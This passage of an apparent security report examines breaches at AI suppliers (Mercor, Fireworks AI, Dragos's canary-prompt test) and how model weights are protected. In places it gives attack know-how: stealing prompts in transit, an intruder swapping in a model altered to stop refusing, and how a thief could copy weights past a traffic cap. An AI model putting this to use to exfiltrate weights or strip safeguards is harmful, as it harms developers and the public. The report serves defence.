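On 1 April 2026, Lisa Gill filed a class action against Mercor in a federal court in California. Her complaint alleges that poor security exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud. The Next Web reported that the exposed records may include the full names and Social Security numbers of current and former contractors and customers.

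The figure of 40,000 is plausible but could be too low. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网, and applicants do a video interview even if they never get work.

In another class action, the plaintiffs allege that Mercor itself shared applicants' background checks with partners in breach of federal rules, monitored contractors' computers and passed the results to clients, and used recorded interviews to train AI. They also allege that Mercor trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. If that is true, an AI developer could receive another company's secrets through its vendor without asking for them. Mercor said it strongly disputed the "speculative claims" in the lawsuits.

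#### Mercor after the breach

Mercor kept growing after the breach. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, and about 91 percent of it came from companies that build large AI models. These figures come from *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which summarises a financial document seen by The Information. Meta had still not resumed work with Mercor that July. The same month, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that Mercor was in talks with investors at twice its previous valuation. Mercor then raised $750 million at that valuation, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*.

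By December 2026 the public argument was about Mercor's sales of training data to Chinese customers. Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, recounts criticism of these sales by the founders of two competing vendors, Micro1 and Scale AI, who would gain if Mercor's American customers left. Mercor's chief executive confirmed that it had Chinese customers but said they brought in less than 1 percent of revenue, and denied helping anyone copy models from OpenAI or Anthropic. But the Chinese business may grow. Osawa, in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, cites two people who say Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and wants more Chinese AI developers as clients.

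### Mixpanel, 2025

OpenAI gave a much fuller account when it lost user records through Mixpanel, an analytics company. It had used Mixpanel to study how developers used the website for its API, which lets other programs use its models. Attackers got into some of Mixpanel's systems with a phishing text message, and Mixpanel detected the campaign on 8 November 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025).

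OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (26 November 2025) lists the exposed fields: account name and email address, approximate location, browser and operating system, referring website, and user or organisation ID. The attackers did not get chats, requests to the models, usage data, passwords, API keys, payment details or government IDs.

OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, notified the affected users and began wider security reviews of its suppliers. According to Security Affairs' *OpenAI data may have been exposed after a cyberattack*, Mixpanel ended all active sessions, replaced the exposed credentials and reset every employee's password.

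The first version of OpenAI's otherwise careful notice, reproduced in OODA Loop's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident*, wrongly stated that the incident had not affected ChatGPT users. OpenAI corrected this on 19 December, saying the data also covered a limited number of ChatGPT users who had sent in help requests or logged in to the developer website. OpenAI said it had notified them at the same time as everyone else and that its understanding of the incident was otherwise unchanged.

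The stolen fields are mainly useful for phishing and contain nothing about how OpenAI trains its models. An email that gives a developer's correct name and organisation ID looks more convincing, and the developer may have an API key worth stealing. OpenAI could probably have avoided part of the loss, because a company can count clicks on a website without giving its analytics supplier anyone's name or email address.

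### Scale AI's open documents, 2025

The data vendor Scale AI ran projects for Google, Meta and xAI in public Google Docs, which anyone with the link could open. Contractors called the system "incredibly janky". Business Insider reviewed 85 of these documents, containing thousands of pages of instructions, training data and project materials, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. They included at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects.

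A public link saves time when thousands of temporary workers need the same manual, but it keeps working after a worker leaves, and the vendor cannot easily tell who has it. Customers could have found this problem by opening a few project links in a browser that wasn't logged in.

Some of the files were also editable. An outsider with the link could have changed the instructions, and contractors following them would have corrupted the training data. That would have been a much easier way to tamper with training than breaking into the developer's systems.

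Scale's customers had another reason to worry that year, when Meta bought a large stake in the company. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that Google then planned to leave because Scale's other customers feared that their plans and methods would leak to Meta. Hovde raises the same concern about foreign investors, who might gain access to American developers' data by buying into a vendor. A contract that forbids the vendor to share files helps, but the vendor's managers would still know their customers' plans and methods.

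### How this differs from losing chip documents

A data vendor, like a contract manufacturer, needs copies of its client's material to do its work. Stolen grading rules may apply to a whole family of models, whereas a stolen schematic describes one product. A competitor can use the rules with a model and enough computing power, but would need parts and a factory to copy the product. Use of the rules would also be hard to detect, because a model trained on them may show no obvious sign of it, while a copied circuit board looks like the original.

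Mercor has published evidence that a small amount of such material can noticeably improve a very large model. In a September 2026 guide, summarised in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, the company said its specialists had prepared 1,928 tasks to train a version of Qwen, Alibaba's downloadable model. The model's first-attempt success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16.11 to 27.29 percent. Mercor sells such tasks and had an incentive to choose a flattering test, so the gain on other kinds of work may be smaller.

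At 10,000 yuan each, the highest price 虎嗅网 reported, a set of that size would cost about 19 million yuan, or just under $3 million. Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, saw far more in the Mercor leak, "billions and billions of value", but he was speaking of every major developer's data together. Developers do spend billions on that data. However, nobody has shown that the thieves got most of it, and much of what they took would be useful only to a company training a similar model for similar tasks.

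The vendor also creates many of the secrets. Apple designed its server racks before it sent the specifications to Foxconn, so it could have left out any page that Foxconn did not need. Alder, by contrast, has no grading rules for the ibuprofen question until Birch's doctor writes them. Alder can shorten the instructions it sends, but it can't withhold answers and rules that Birch itself writes. It can only ask Birch to delete its copies once the work is finished.

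After deleting a customer's data, a vendor still has the experience it gained from the work and can sell it again. Vendors may adapt or reuse their environments, and some offer standard datasets to several buyers, according to EconoTimes' summary of reporting by ChinaTalk and Forbes. This is ordinary business when the vendor owns the dataset, but it becomes a leak if the new version carries over one customer's private instructions. Even the vendor may find it hard to tell the two apart.

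### How long the secrets stay valuable

There is a good case that this exposure matters little. Training methods change quickly. ajing describes customers revising the same grading rules repeatedly within a few months. A thief gets one version, without the experience that led to it. The thief also has to separate the useful records from the padding, usually without the results of the tests that customers run to tell them apart.

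The knowledge also spreads without theft, when vendors hire each other's staff or sell similar work to several developers. Mercor offered employees of rival vendors signing bonuses of $500,000, $1 million and sometimes as much as $2 million, according to messages seen by Forbes. Anyone who accepts brings a good understanding of what the customers want. Forbes also reported that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, though this estimate is third-hand, from two entrepreneurs who said they heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. A developer that can order similar tasks from the same vendor has less to gain from stolen ones.

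The customers' behaviour partly supports this argument. OpenAI carried on with its projects, and developers as a group bought more from Mercor after the breach than before. They may have judged the loss small, or had nowhere else to find so many experts at short notice. Meta and Google acted as if the secrets mattered, and Google planned to leave Scale even though no theft had occurred.

Old grading rules can still help a rival that is further behind. An employee who moves to the rival remembers the general approach but not the exact wording of thousands of rules, which a stolen archive contains. The former employer also knows that the employee has left, whereas a developer may never learn who bought a stolen archive. Such a theft probably reduces the developer's lead in the skills that the files cover, but it doesn't give the rival the model itself.

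The records differ greatly in how long they stay valuable. A contractor's Social Security number can be useful to a criminal for decades, and the contractor can do little about it. Test questions lose their value to the developer once the answers leak, because a high score may then mean only that a model has seen the answers. The developer can repair much of its own damage by replacing the exposed tests and continuing to revise its grading rules, which it would have done anyway.

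## Credentials and access given to suppliers

Until someone cancels it, a stolen access key lets a thief read the files it protects and any added later, whereas a stolen grading guide reveals only what it contained when it was taken.

Leaked credentials can keep working for years. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* reports a test of 10,616 keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, found in public places such as code repositories and datasets. All worked when Truffle first found them, and 88 percent still worked in August 2026. Of these, 768 gave full control of a company's account. Truffle sells software that analyses such keys, and these keys did not leak through suppliers in particular, but the result suggests that many owners never learn of the leak or never act on it.

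An intruder is also harder to spot when using a supplier's key. If Birch, the invented data vendor, logs in to Alder's storage every night to collect new questions, an intruder who uses Birch's key to collect them at the same hour looks just like Birch. Alder could notice a login from an odd address or an unusually large download, but only if it knows what Birch normally does.

In principle, a stolen key exposes only what it can open, such as a single folder. This limit failed badly in the attack on Cursor in October 2026 because the folder contained other keys.

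### Fireworks AI, October 2026

On 6 October Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to David, Fireworks said in its first bulletin that the intruder had reached settings for evaluation jobs (tests of how well a model performs) in a limited number of customer accounts. The settings included keys customers had stored for other services. Fireworks said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or live traffic.

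Fireworks AI's update of 9 November said the intruder had also reached billing information and, for some accounts, datasets and "incomplete" model weights, which could mean partly trained models or fragments of finished ones. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) adds that Fireworks found no effect on its inference service or two of its other products.

By then the second intrusion had also happened, through the host of Fireworks' research machines. The host had a security incident on 23 October, and the next day the attacker went through it to Fireworks' development machines and ran a program there, which exposed more customer data. A customer that had replaced every key after the first breach could still have lost data this way.

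Fireworks has not said how the attacker first got the company's internal credentials. Uber, Cursor and Notion each trace a loss to Fireworks, but David found no public statement confirming that one intrusion caused all three.

#### Uber

According to David's summary of Uber's notice to the state of Iowa, the attacker read the licence data in Uber's cloud environment on 7 October without setting off Uber's alerts. Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* describes the same notices but places the data in Uber's account with the provider. In both versions, the attacker used the supplier's real credentials and did not need to break into Uber.

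Fireworks had discovered the misuse the day before but did not warn Uber until 9 October. Uber then cut the connection. If Fireworks had cancelled every credential that could reach a customer on the day it found the problem, the attacker might never have read the licences.

*Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI* (Stan, 2026) puts the number of drivers in state filings at nearly 7,900. Uber has not given a total. It told drivers it had found no misuse of the data and offered them free credit monitoring.

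#### Cursor

Cursor makes a coding tool and belongs to SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models, so this attack came closer to an AI developer than the other two. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, dated 13 November, sets out how the attacker moved from one system to the next:

1. The attacker obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks. It opened a storage area containing records of coding agents at work, mostly from 2025, which Cursor was allowed to use for training models.
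2. A few of the records contained working credentials that nobody had removed.
3. With those credentials the attacker got into some of Cursor's office software and copied archived source code, customer support emails and more credentials, which users had sent to the support team.
4. On 29 October the attacker used a stolen credential to put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, an add-on for programmers, on the server that delivered extensions to Cursor's users.

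Fireworks' key was read-only, so the attacker could not change files in the storage area but could read the credentials stored there and use them elsewhere. Cursor says that the records covered fewer than 0.05 percent of users who had not switched on its Privacy Mode, and that fewer than 0.01 percent of customers had credentials exposed.

Up to 5,000 users may have received the altered extension during the roughly 11 hours it was available. It tried to give the attacker permanent access to their computers. Cursor's *Security notice*, published the same day, said this would fail on most machines because of mistakes in the attacker's code, although the extension still sent the attacker details of the machine. The notice listed one affected version, but the November update listed two.

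The altered copies carried the name of Anthropic's product, though Anthropic had no part in making or distributing them. An AI developer can therefore be drawn into a breach that began with another company's supplier.

Cursor kept the code it ships to users in a separate system, which the attacker never reached. Without that separation, the attacker might have been able to tamper with Cursor itself.

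#### Notion

Notion used Fireworks to run open models inside its product and to classify conversations for a feature called Insights, which showed customers how they were using AI. In the notice that Greig quotes, Notion said it learned of the incident on 2 November, disconnected Fireworks and deleted all its data there. Four days later Fireworks told Notion that the attackers might already have accessed customer data.

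*Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1 percent of Notion's workspaces, and that most of the transcripts could not be linked to a specific workspace. Notion has not said that a key to its own systems was involved. The attackers seem to have used access inside Fireworks to reach copies of Notion's data, so this case is more like the Mercor breach than Uber's. The transcripts probably came from stored files, since Fireworks says its inference service was unaffected.

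Notion heard from Fireworks 27 days after the discovery of the first intrusion and nine days after the second. Uber heard within three days.

Some ordinary measures would have reduced these losses, though each has a gap. Cursor widened its use of network restrictions after the attack. The other measures in the table are inferred from what the companies reported.

| Customer | What would have narrowed the loss | Where it falls short |
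|---|---|---|
| Uber | Removing licence records as soon as Fireworks had used them | The current batch is still there to read |
| Cursor | Removing credentials from the records before sharing them | Automatic scans miss some |
| Cursor | A key that works only from Fireworks' network | No help if the intruder is already inside that network |
| Notion | Deleting each transcript once Fireworks had classified it | No help if the intruder copies transcripts as they arrive |

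### The market for stolen model access

Fireworks blames a group that makes money from "LLMjacking", which means using or selling someone else's paid access to a large language model. Bot Mutiny could not check this claim. The motive is plausible because every answer from a large model costs money to produce, and a thief with a working key can sell answers at a discount while the key's owner gets the bill.

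Google's security researchers described the trade in stolen access in early November 2026. According to Greig, they had seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and some organisations were charged as much as $1 million before they shut the thieves out. The victims included banks, shops, technology companies and transport firms on several continents. Some groups now specialise in breaking in and hand the access to others who resell it.

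These figures come from victims whose cases Google investigated, and their losses were unusually large. The figures therefore don't show the typical loss or the size of the market. A cap on daily spending would have kept most such bills small.

When thieves use an AI developer's model, the developer keeps the weights and may even get paid, but it loses track of who its users are. Someone it has banned for trying to build malware could come back as a reseller's customer, and the developer would see only a respectable company's account.

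### Dragos's two million prompts

A thief can copy a prompt, the text a user sends to a model, without removing the original, so the user and the provider may never know. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a test designed to catch such thieves. Moore, the chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos, also ran the scan of server management controllers.

From July to November 2026, Dragos's team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. The team planted unique web links and credentials in each prompt, including working AWS keys to empty accounts with full logging. No legitimate system had any reason to use the keys. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that Dragos could trace any use of a secret to the exact prompt, model and privacy setting because each secret appeared in only one place.

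The team also tried to map where prompts go. Customers often send them to a router, a company that forwards each prompt to one of many inference providers. That provider may pass it on again. Dragos traced about two thousand routes, several hundred of which included a system it could not identify.

#### Break-ins at three providers

Dragos found attackers stealing data from three hosting providers, starting in mid-July. None of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. Those requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. The attackers tried some of the keys within hours. They looked for more credentials and tried to switch on AI models at the account owner's expense and to create their own users to keep their access.

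One attacker appears to have been inside two of the providers at once, because keys sent to both turned up together on a rented server.

Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concluded that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. If so, "zero data retention", a setting under which the provider promises not to store a prompt, could not have protected the keys. The setting helps against a later theft of files, but not against someone who is reading the traffic. Some of the requests stolen from the other two providers did have this setting.

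#### Leaks without a break-in

Some sellers on an open marketplace for AI services offered models at the lowest price and recorded whatever customers sent. One person in France took passwords from two of the prompts and tried to log in with them by hand. Dragos also found a router quietly sending some of its traffic to this marketplace. The router's operator said it had stopped doing so.

A Chinese AI developer, which Dragos did not name, fetched the links Dragos had planted in more than half the prompts sent to its models between July and October. It did so for about two thirds of the requests marked for no data collection or zero retention. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one of the prompts, someone posted its link in a chat on the workplace app Feishu, and within two minutes people had opened it on six devices in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight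 characters of that link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy. The fetches alone could be the work of an automatic scanner that keeps nothing.

The AI router OpenRouter responded by removing three providers and withdrawing the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, the addresses to which it sends requests. It made some of these changes only as a precaution, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026). OpenRouter said the research showed no breach of its own systems.

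#### What the test can't measure

The test is strong evidence that theft happened, because an unused secret key does not end up on an attacker's server by accident, but it is much weaker evidence of how common theft is. Dragos detects only thieves who use what they steal, so it would miss a spy who reads prompts but never uses the keys. On the other hand, two million is the number of prompts, not thefts, and three breached providers are little evidence of how common breaches are across the industry without the number of providers tested.

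Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied other customers' requests too. This is reasonable, since the bait travelled with real traffic, but it is an inference. Neither Dragos nor OpenRouter has named the providers or said whether OpenRouter removed the same three that Dragos caught. Nothing published connects this case with Fireworks, though the late October dates might lead readers to compare them.

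### Access to developers' own models

Most of the keys in these cases belonged to companies that use AI models. The incident closest to a leading developer's secrets involved Mythos, a model that Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using Mythos without permission through an Anthropic supplier's environment. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond the supplier's environment or affected its own systems.

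The group could use the model but did not have a copy of it, so Anthropic could end the access by closing the route. It could not take back any answers the group had already received. That hardly matters for most models, but Anthropic had restricted Mythos because of what its answers could help people do. A supplier's worker who shares a login can therefore undo a developer's decision about who can use a dangerous model, even if nobody copies the weights.

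Suppliers' access can also cause incidents without any theft. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported incidents in 2026 during security tests of their models, and Ofonagoro linked them to one testing company, Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that one of the incidents involved several of its customers and attributes it to a human oversight in the design of a test. Because the three competitors shared a supplier, the same mistake could affect all of them even though their security teams were separate. A developer can inspect a tester's environment before running a model in it, much as TSMC checks a server before installing it.

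### Why the chip cases offer little guidance

The best-known chip cases mostly involve copied files. LockBit threatened to publish logins to TSMC's network, but nobody has shown that any of them worked. The case most like Uber's is RansomExx's unconfirmed claim about an AMI code server, which the group may have reached using Gigabyte's access.

Chip companies give suppliers such access, including the high-level logins that vendors use to service factory machines. An intruder with one of those logins would be in much the same position as the one who read Uber's licence records, but with process recipes within reach.

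The lack of public cases may partly reflect who has a reason to disclose a breach. An extortion group advertises stolen files because it wants to be paid for them, while an intruder who is quietly using a login has good reason to keep it secret. Uber filed notices with US states because the attacker had taken drivers' personal information. A fab that lost a process recipe would not have to file such notices, because a recipe contains no personal information.

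TSMC's response to the Kinmax theft is of limited use to AI developers. Kinmax did not need the leaked settings once a server was installed, so TSMC could change them. An inference provider needs its key every day, and a new key is as exposed as the old one if the intruder is still in the provider's systems. A repair technician needs a login repeatedly but not constantly, so the fab can switch it off between visits. AI developers can do the same with the logins of outside testers and of contractors whose projects have ended.

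Cutting off an inference provider is easier than cutting off a chip supplier. Notion and Cursor were able to move their work away from Fireworks within weeks because other hosts can run the same open models. A developer partway through training a large model on a cloud company's machines cannot switch this way, and that company's staff and systems may be able to access the weights.

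## Stolen signing keys and model weights that cannot be replaced

In 2023, hackers stole signing keys from MSI, a Taiwanese maker of motherboards and laptops. MSI could not cancel the keys as easily as a stolen login, and a stolen AI model is even harder to recover from.

### MSI, 2023

An extortion group called Money Message said it had taken source code from MSI and asked for $4 million to return or delete it, according to Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*. The group later began publishing the files, saying that MSI had decided not to pay.

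The firmware security company Binarly searched the published code and found private signing keys. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) reports firmware signing keys for 57 MSI products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 166. Boot Guard checks firmware as a machine starts. Help Net Security and Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* give the Boot Guard number as 116, but this is probably a typing error, because the list Binarly put online has 166 systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Boot Guard Keys From MSI Hack Posted, Endangering PCs*.

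MSI acknowledged the breach and urged customers to download firmware only from its official website. Intel said on 8 May 2023 that it was investigating the researchers' claims, that manufacturers generate their own Boot Guard keys, and that these are not Intel's signing keys (ServeTheHome, *Intel Boot Guard OEM private key allegedly leaked*, 2023).

Boot Guard keys had also leaked in 2022 from LCFC, which builds laptops for Lenovo, and Binarly later found one of those keys in use on both Intel and Supermicro devices. Binarly took this as a hint that, contrary to Intel's account, Intel might be generating keys for manufacturers. Both companies may instead have shipped a sample key that came with shared code. Either way, a key stolen from one manufacturer may work on another's machines. Binarly thought the MSI leak also affected devices from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel.

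### How Boot Guard checks a machine

Signing keys come in pairs. The manufacturer signs files with the private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone with the public key can check a signature but can't make one. Boot Guard uses two such pairs, along with hashes. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the hash.

1. In the factory, the manufacturer records the fingerprint of its main public key in fuses inside the chipset. Nobody can reset a fuse once it has blown.
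2. The manufacturer signs a small file, the Key Manifest, with its main private key. This file contains the fingerprint of a second public key.
3. With the second private key it signs the Boot Policy Manifest, which contains the fingerprint of the first block of firmware.
4. When the machine starts, the processor compares the main public key with the fuses, checks both signatures, and computes the fingerprint of the first block. If everything matches, the firmware runs.

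Altering the first block changes its fingerprint, so the check normally fails. But an attacker with the private keys can write and sign new manifests for the altered block, and the machine then accepts it as genuine. Binarly called Boot Guard "completely ineffective" in that situation.

The attacker still has to get the altered firmware onto the machine. One way is to trick the owner into installing a fake update, which MSI's advice should help prevent. The advice doesn't stop an attacker who already controls the operating system or has physical access to the machine. With the key, such an attacker can install a program that starts before the operating system and can survive its reinstallation.

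### Why MSI could not simply change the keys

A company can change a password by editing the record its server checks, but nobody can edit the record that Boot Guard checks, which is stored in fuses in the customer's machine. MSI could generate a new main key in seconds, but the machines it had already sold would reject anything signed with it. If MSI kept using the old key, those machines would accept updates from the thief as well as from MSI.

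Losing only the second key would be less serious. The manufacturer could sign a new Key Manifest that names a replacement, but the machine would also have to refuse the old manifest. Otherwise, an attacker could restore it. Binarly found private keys of both kinds in the MSI code and said that revoking such keys can take years or be impossible by design.

Binarly sells tools that detect leaked keys, so it benefits from alarm about them. But it also examined the firmware on MSI's website for suspicious changes and concluded that nobody had planted malicious code during the breach. The leaked keys mostly concern three generations of Intel chips for PCs and small servers, sold from about 2020, so few large AI servers are likely to depend on them.

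Manufacturers have repeatedly exposed signing keys by mistake. Binarly's *Boot Guard cannot be trusted on multiple Clevo-based devices* (2025) reports that firmware updates for machines built by Clevo, which makes laptops for other brands, contained the private Boot Guard keys. Anyone who downloaded an update had the keys without needing to steal them. Devices from several brands relied on these keys, and some had received updates only a few months before the report.

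### Secrets ranked by how well a company can recover

| Stolen secret | What its owner can do | What the owner can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Password or API key | Cancel it and issue another | Whatever the thief read or changed first |
| Server address or setting | Change it, at the cost of some work and downtime | The thief's knowledge of the old layout |
| Signing key that updatable software checks | Send out an update that trusts a new key | The risk to machines whose owners never install it |
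| Signing key fixed in hardware | Replace the chip or the whole machine | The risk to every machine still in use |
| Chip or server design | Bring out a newer design | The loss of secrecy |
| Model weights | Train a newer model | The thief's use of the old one |

The table ranks thefts by how easily a company can recover from them, not by how much damage they do. A stolen password that opens a folder of sensitive files can harm its owner more than a stolen copy of an old circuit-board drawing. Fireworks was already revoking stolen credentials when Greig reported on its breaches, but its customers had lost data by then.

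Designs and weights share the bottom of the ranking, but weights are much easier to use. Someone who steals weights doesn't need a factory, only computers and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which the thief might be able to work out from the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates that OpenAI spent $78 million to train GPT-4 and Google nearly $200 million to train Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. These prices are old, but a thief still avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model.

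A stolen model loses commercial value as competitors release better ones, but it remains just as capable of helping someone write malware. Machines with a leaked key in their fuses eventually wear out, while copies of a model do not. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them, which may help the thief build the next model.

### Which suppliers can reach the weights

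Most suppliers do not need the weights. A data vendor needs questions and grading rules, and a server maker needs drawings and firmware. If a copy of the weights turns up at either, the developer can usually remove it without losing the service.

A cloud host needs the developer's model weights in some form. During training, the developer's software repeatedly saves the unfinished weights to storage in the host's buildings. To answer users, it loads the finished weights into the memory of the host's machines.

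Only some resellers of model access need the model's weights. Amazon sells access to Claude, and Microsoft to OpenAI's models, from their own data centres, so they have to run copies there. Other resellers only pass requests along, which doesn't require the weights. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a gateway that works this way, forwarding a user's encrypted prompt to the machine running the model.

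Inference providers mostly run models whose weights anyone can download, so a thief gains nothing by copying those. The secret models are the versions that customers have trained on their own data. An outside tester can usually work through a public login. If a test requires retraining the model or looking inside it, the developer can let the tester do so on the developer's machines.

The group that used Mythos without permission in April 2026 also had access without a copy of the weights. It got in on the day Anthropic announced the limited release and kept using the model regularly, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group supported its claims with screenshots and a live demonstration.

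#### A host that served the wrong weights

A company that controls the machines can also change the model, and so can anyone who breaks in. In November 2026, an intruder replaced a DeepSeek model that the inference provider Prime Intellect was running for customers. The replacement was a public copy that someone had altered so that it hardly ever refused a request, and it answered customers for about 53 hours from 8 to 10 November.

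Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026) compares the original model with the altered copy on three sets of harmful requests. Refusals fell from 98 of 100 to one in the first set, from 304 of 313 to two in the second, and from 198 of 240 to none in the third. Scores on two tests of ability did not change, so a customer who monitored only the quality of the answers would probably not have noticed the alteration.

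Unlike theft, this kind of damage is easy to repair, because the host can reload the original weights. Customers then have to review the altered model's outputs, and Prime Intellect recommended this to anyone who relied on the refusals. A host could catch the next substitution by comparing the weights' fingerprint with a known value before running them, much as Boot Guard does with firmware.

### Protecting weights on someone else's machines

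#### Encryption at rest

Alder, the invented developer, can encrypt its weights before saving them on a host's drives and keep the decryption key itself. A technician who steals a drive then can't use the weights on it. But the machine can't run an encrypted model, so Alder has to send the key whenever the model starts. From then on the decrypted weights are in the machine's memory, where an ordinary host's administrators may be able to read them. If Alder lets the host manage the key, those administrators may be able to decrypt the weights even before the model starts.

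#### Hardware-protected computing

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor and the AI chip keep a protected area of memory that the host's software cannot read. The hardware also signs a certificate, called an attestation, identifying the program running inside.

Alder could use it by having the host start a protected machine with Alder's program on it. The hardware sends Alder a certificate containing the loaded program's fingerprint, and Alder compares this with the fingerprint of the program it approved. If they match, Alder sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area. The model then runs on the host's machine without the host seeing the weights.

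The certificate identifies the program but can't show that it is safe, so a mistake in Alder's code could still let the weights out. The host also has the machine in its building, with time and tools to attack it, and can switch it off at any time.

The certificate depends on a signing key inside the chip. An attacker who extracts that key can sign a false certificate, and Alder will send its decryption key to the wrong machine. The attacker would then have the weights permanently, even if the chip maker stopped trusting the signing key an hour later. Chip makers can limit the danger by giving each chip its own key, whereas in the Boot Guard leaks a single key could work on two manufacturers' devices.

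Miller reports that OpenRouter cut off a provider that sells only hardware-protected inference, apparently one of three it disconnected after the Dragos test. This is weak evidence against the technology, because OpenRouter made some of its changes as a precaution. But it suggests that buyers should check the certificates themselves and not rely on the label.

#### Access limits

RAND recommended that developers keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and give fewer people access to the weights. Each new host makes both harder because it brings its own buildings and maintenance staff. OpenAI's list of suppliers includes six cloud companies but does not show how many of them hold weights.

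A developer can also limit how fast data leaves. Suppose Alder's model takes up two terabytes and serves 10,000 people at once, each receiving 300 bytes of text a second, which is far faster than anyone reads. The answers total three megabytes a second. If Alder caps outgoing traffic at that rate, a thief using all of it would need almost eight days to copy the weights, during which every user would lose service. A thief who used only a tenth of the capacity to avoid notice would need about eleven weeks.

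The cap has weaknesses. A thief could shrink the weights to perhaps a quarter of their size by storing each number less precisely, and so get a slightly worse model in a quarter of the time. Alder also needs fast connections to move new models between data centres, and a thief may find one. On rented machines, the host owns the network, and its administrators could lift the cap.

The large size of a model's weights does little to prevent theft if nobody measures outbound network traffic. Lapsus$ claimed to have taken four terabytes from Mercor, and Nitrogen claimed eight from Foxconn. Neither total is proven, but each is larger than Alder's model.

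#### From RAND's study to current practice

RAND based its 2024 study partly on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies. It concluded that developers had not yet fully implemented its urgent recommendations, though most were feasible within about a year. Confidential computing was harder, but had strong support in the industry. RAND also judged that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable attackers, such as the best-resourced states, and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop, until 2029.

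Developers have since adopted or tested some of these ideas. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced early limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published white papers on protected inference, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing the technology, according to Miller. With private inference, the provider promises users that it cannot read their prompts. The same hardware could keep a developer's weights from its host, but OpenAI's test of private inference does not show that it already protects its weights this way.

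### Whether anyone has stolen weights through a supplier

No theft of a leading developer's weights through a supplier has been publicly confirmed. The nearest confirmed case is the first Fireworks intrusion. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reported that it affected "incomplete models" in some accounts. Fireworks has not said whose models they were or whether anyone could run them. According to 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), the company later moved some training jobs to an isolated environment with extra storage and network protection. This move suggests that it thought the old arrangement was too open.

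Two well-known models have leaked, one from Meta in 2023 and one from Mistral in 2024. RAND cites both leaks and counts one, and perhaps both, as the permanent loss of a model that was then among the best. Meta had been giving its weights to approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. Neither leak came through a supplier, but both companies lost control of their weights after giving outsiders a complete copy. A supplier with a complete copy could cause the same loss.

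The lack of a confirmed case is only modestly reassuring, because a developer that didn't notice the transfer might never learn that someone was privately running a stolen copy.

### Where a model differs from a signing key

MSI's keys were in its source code, so anyone who stole the code also got the keys. A manufacturer can instead keep a signing key in a hardware security module, a sealed device that signs files on request and never releases the key. RAND proposed developing similar hardware for AI, which would hold the weights and release only the model's answers. This is much harder to build because a large model runs on many chips at once and handles requests continuously, while a manufacturer may sign new firmware only a few times a year.

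A signing key is small enough for an employee to photograph, so no limit on network traffic would prevent its theft. Model weights are large enough for a developer to notice them being transferred, and they are a single object that it can keep in a few places. Research methods are too scattered for that, so a developer might reasonably protect its weights to a higher standard than its methods, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out.

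The theft of model weights would therefore be a permanent loss, like MSI's, and a worse one, because no developer can recall a stolen model by replacing hardware. But far fewer suppliers could cause it. A developer may have hundreds of suppliers and only a handful that run its models. It can ask those few who holds the decryption keys, which of their staff can access a running machine, and who would notice two terabytes being copied out.

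## Malicious code that arrives in a supplier's product

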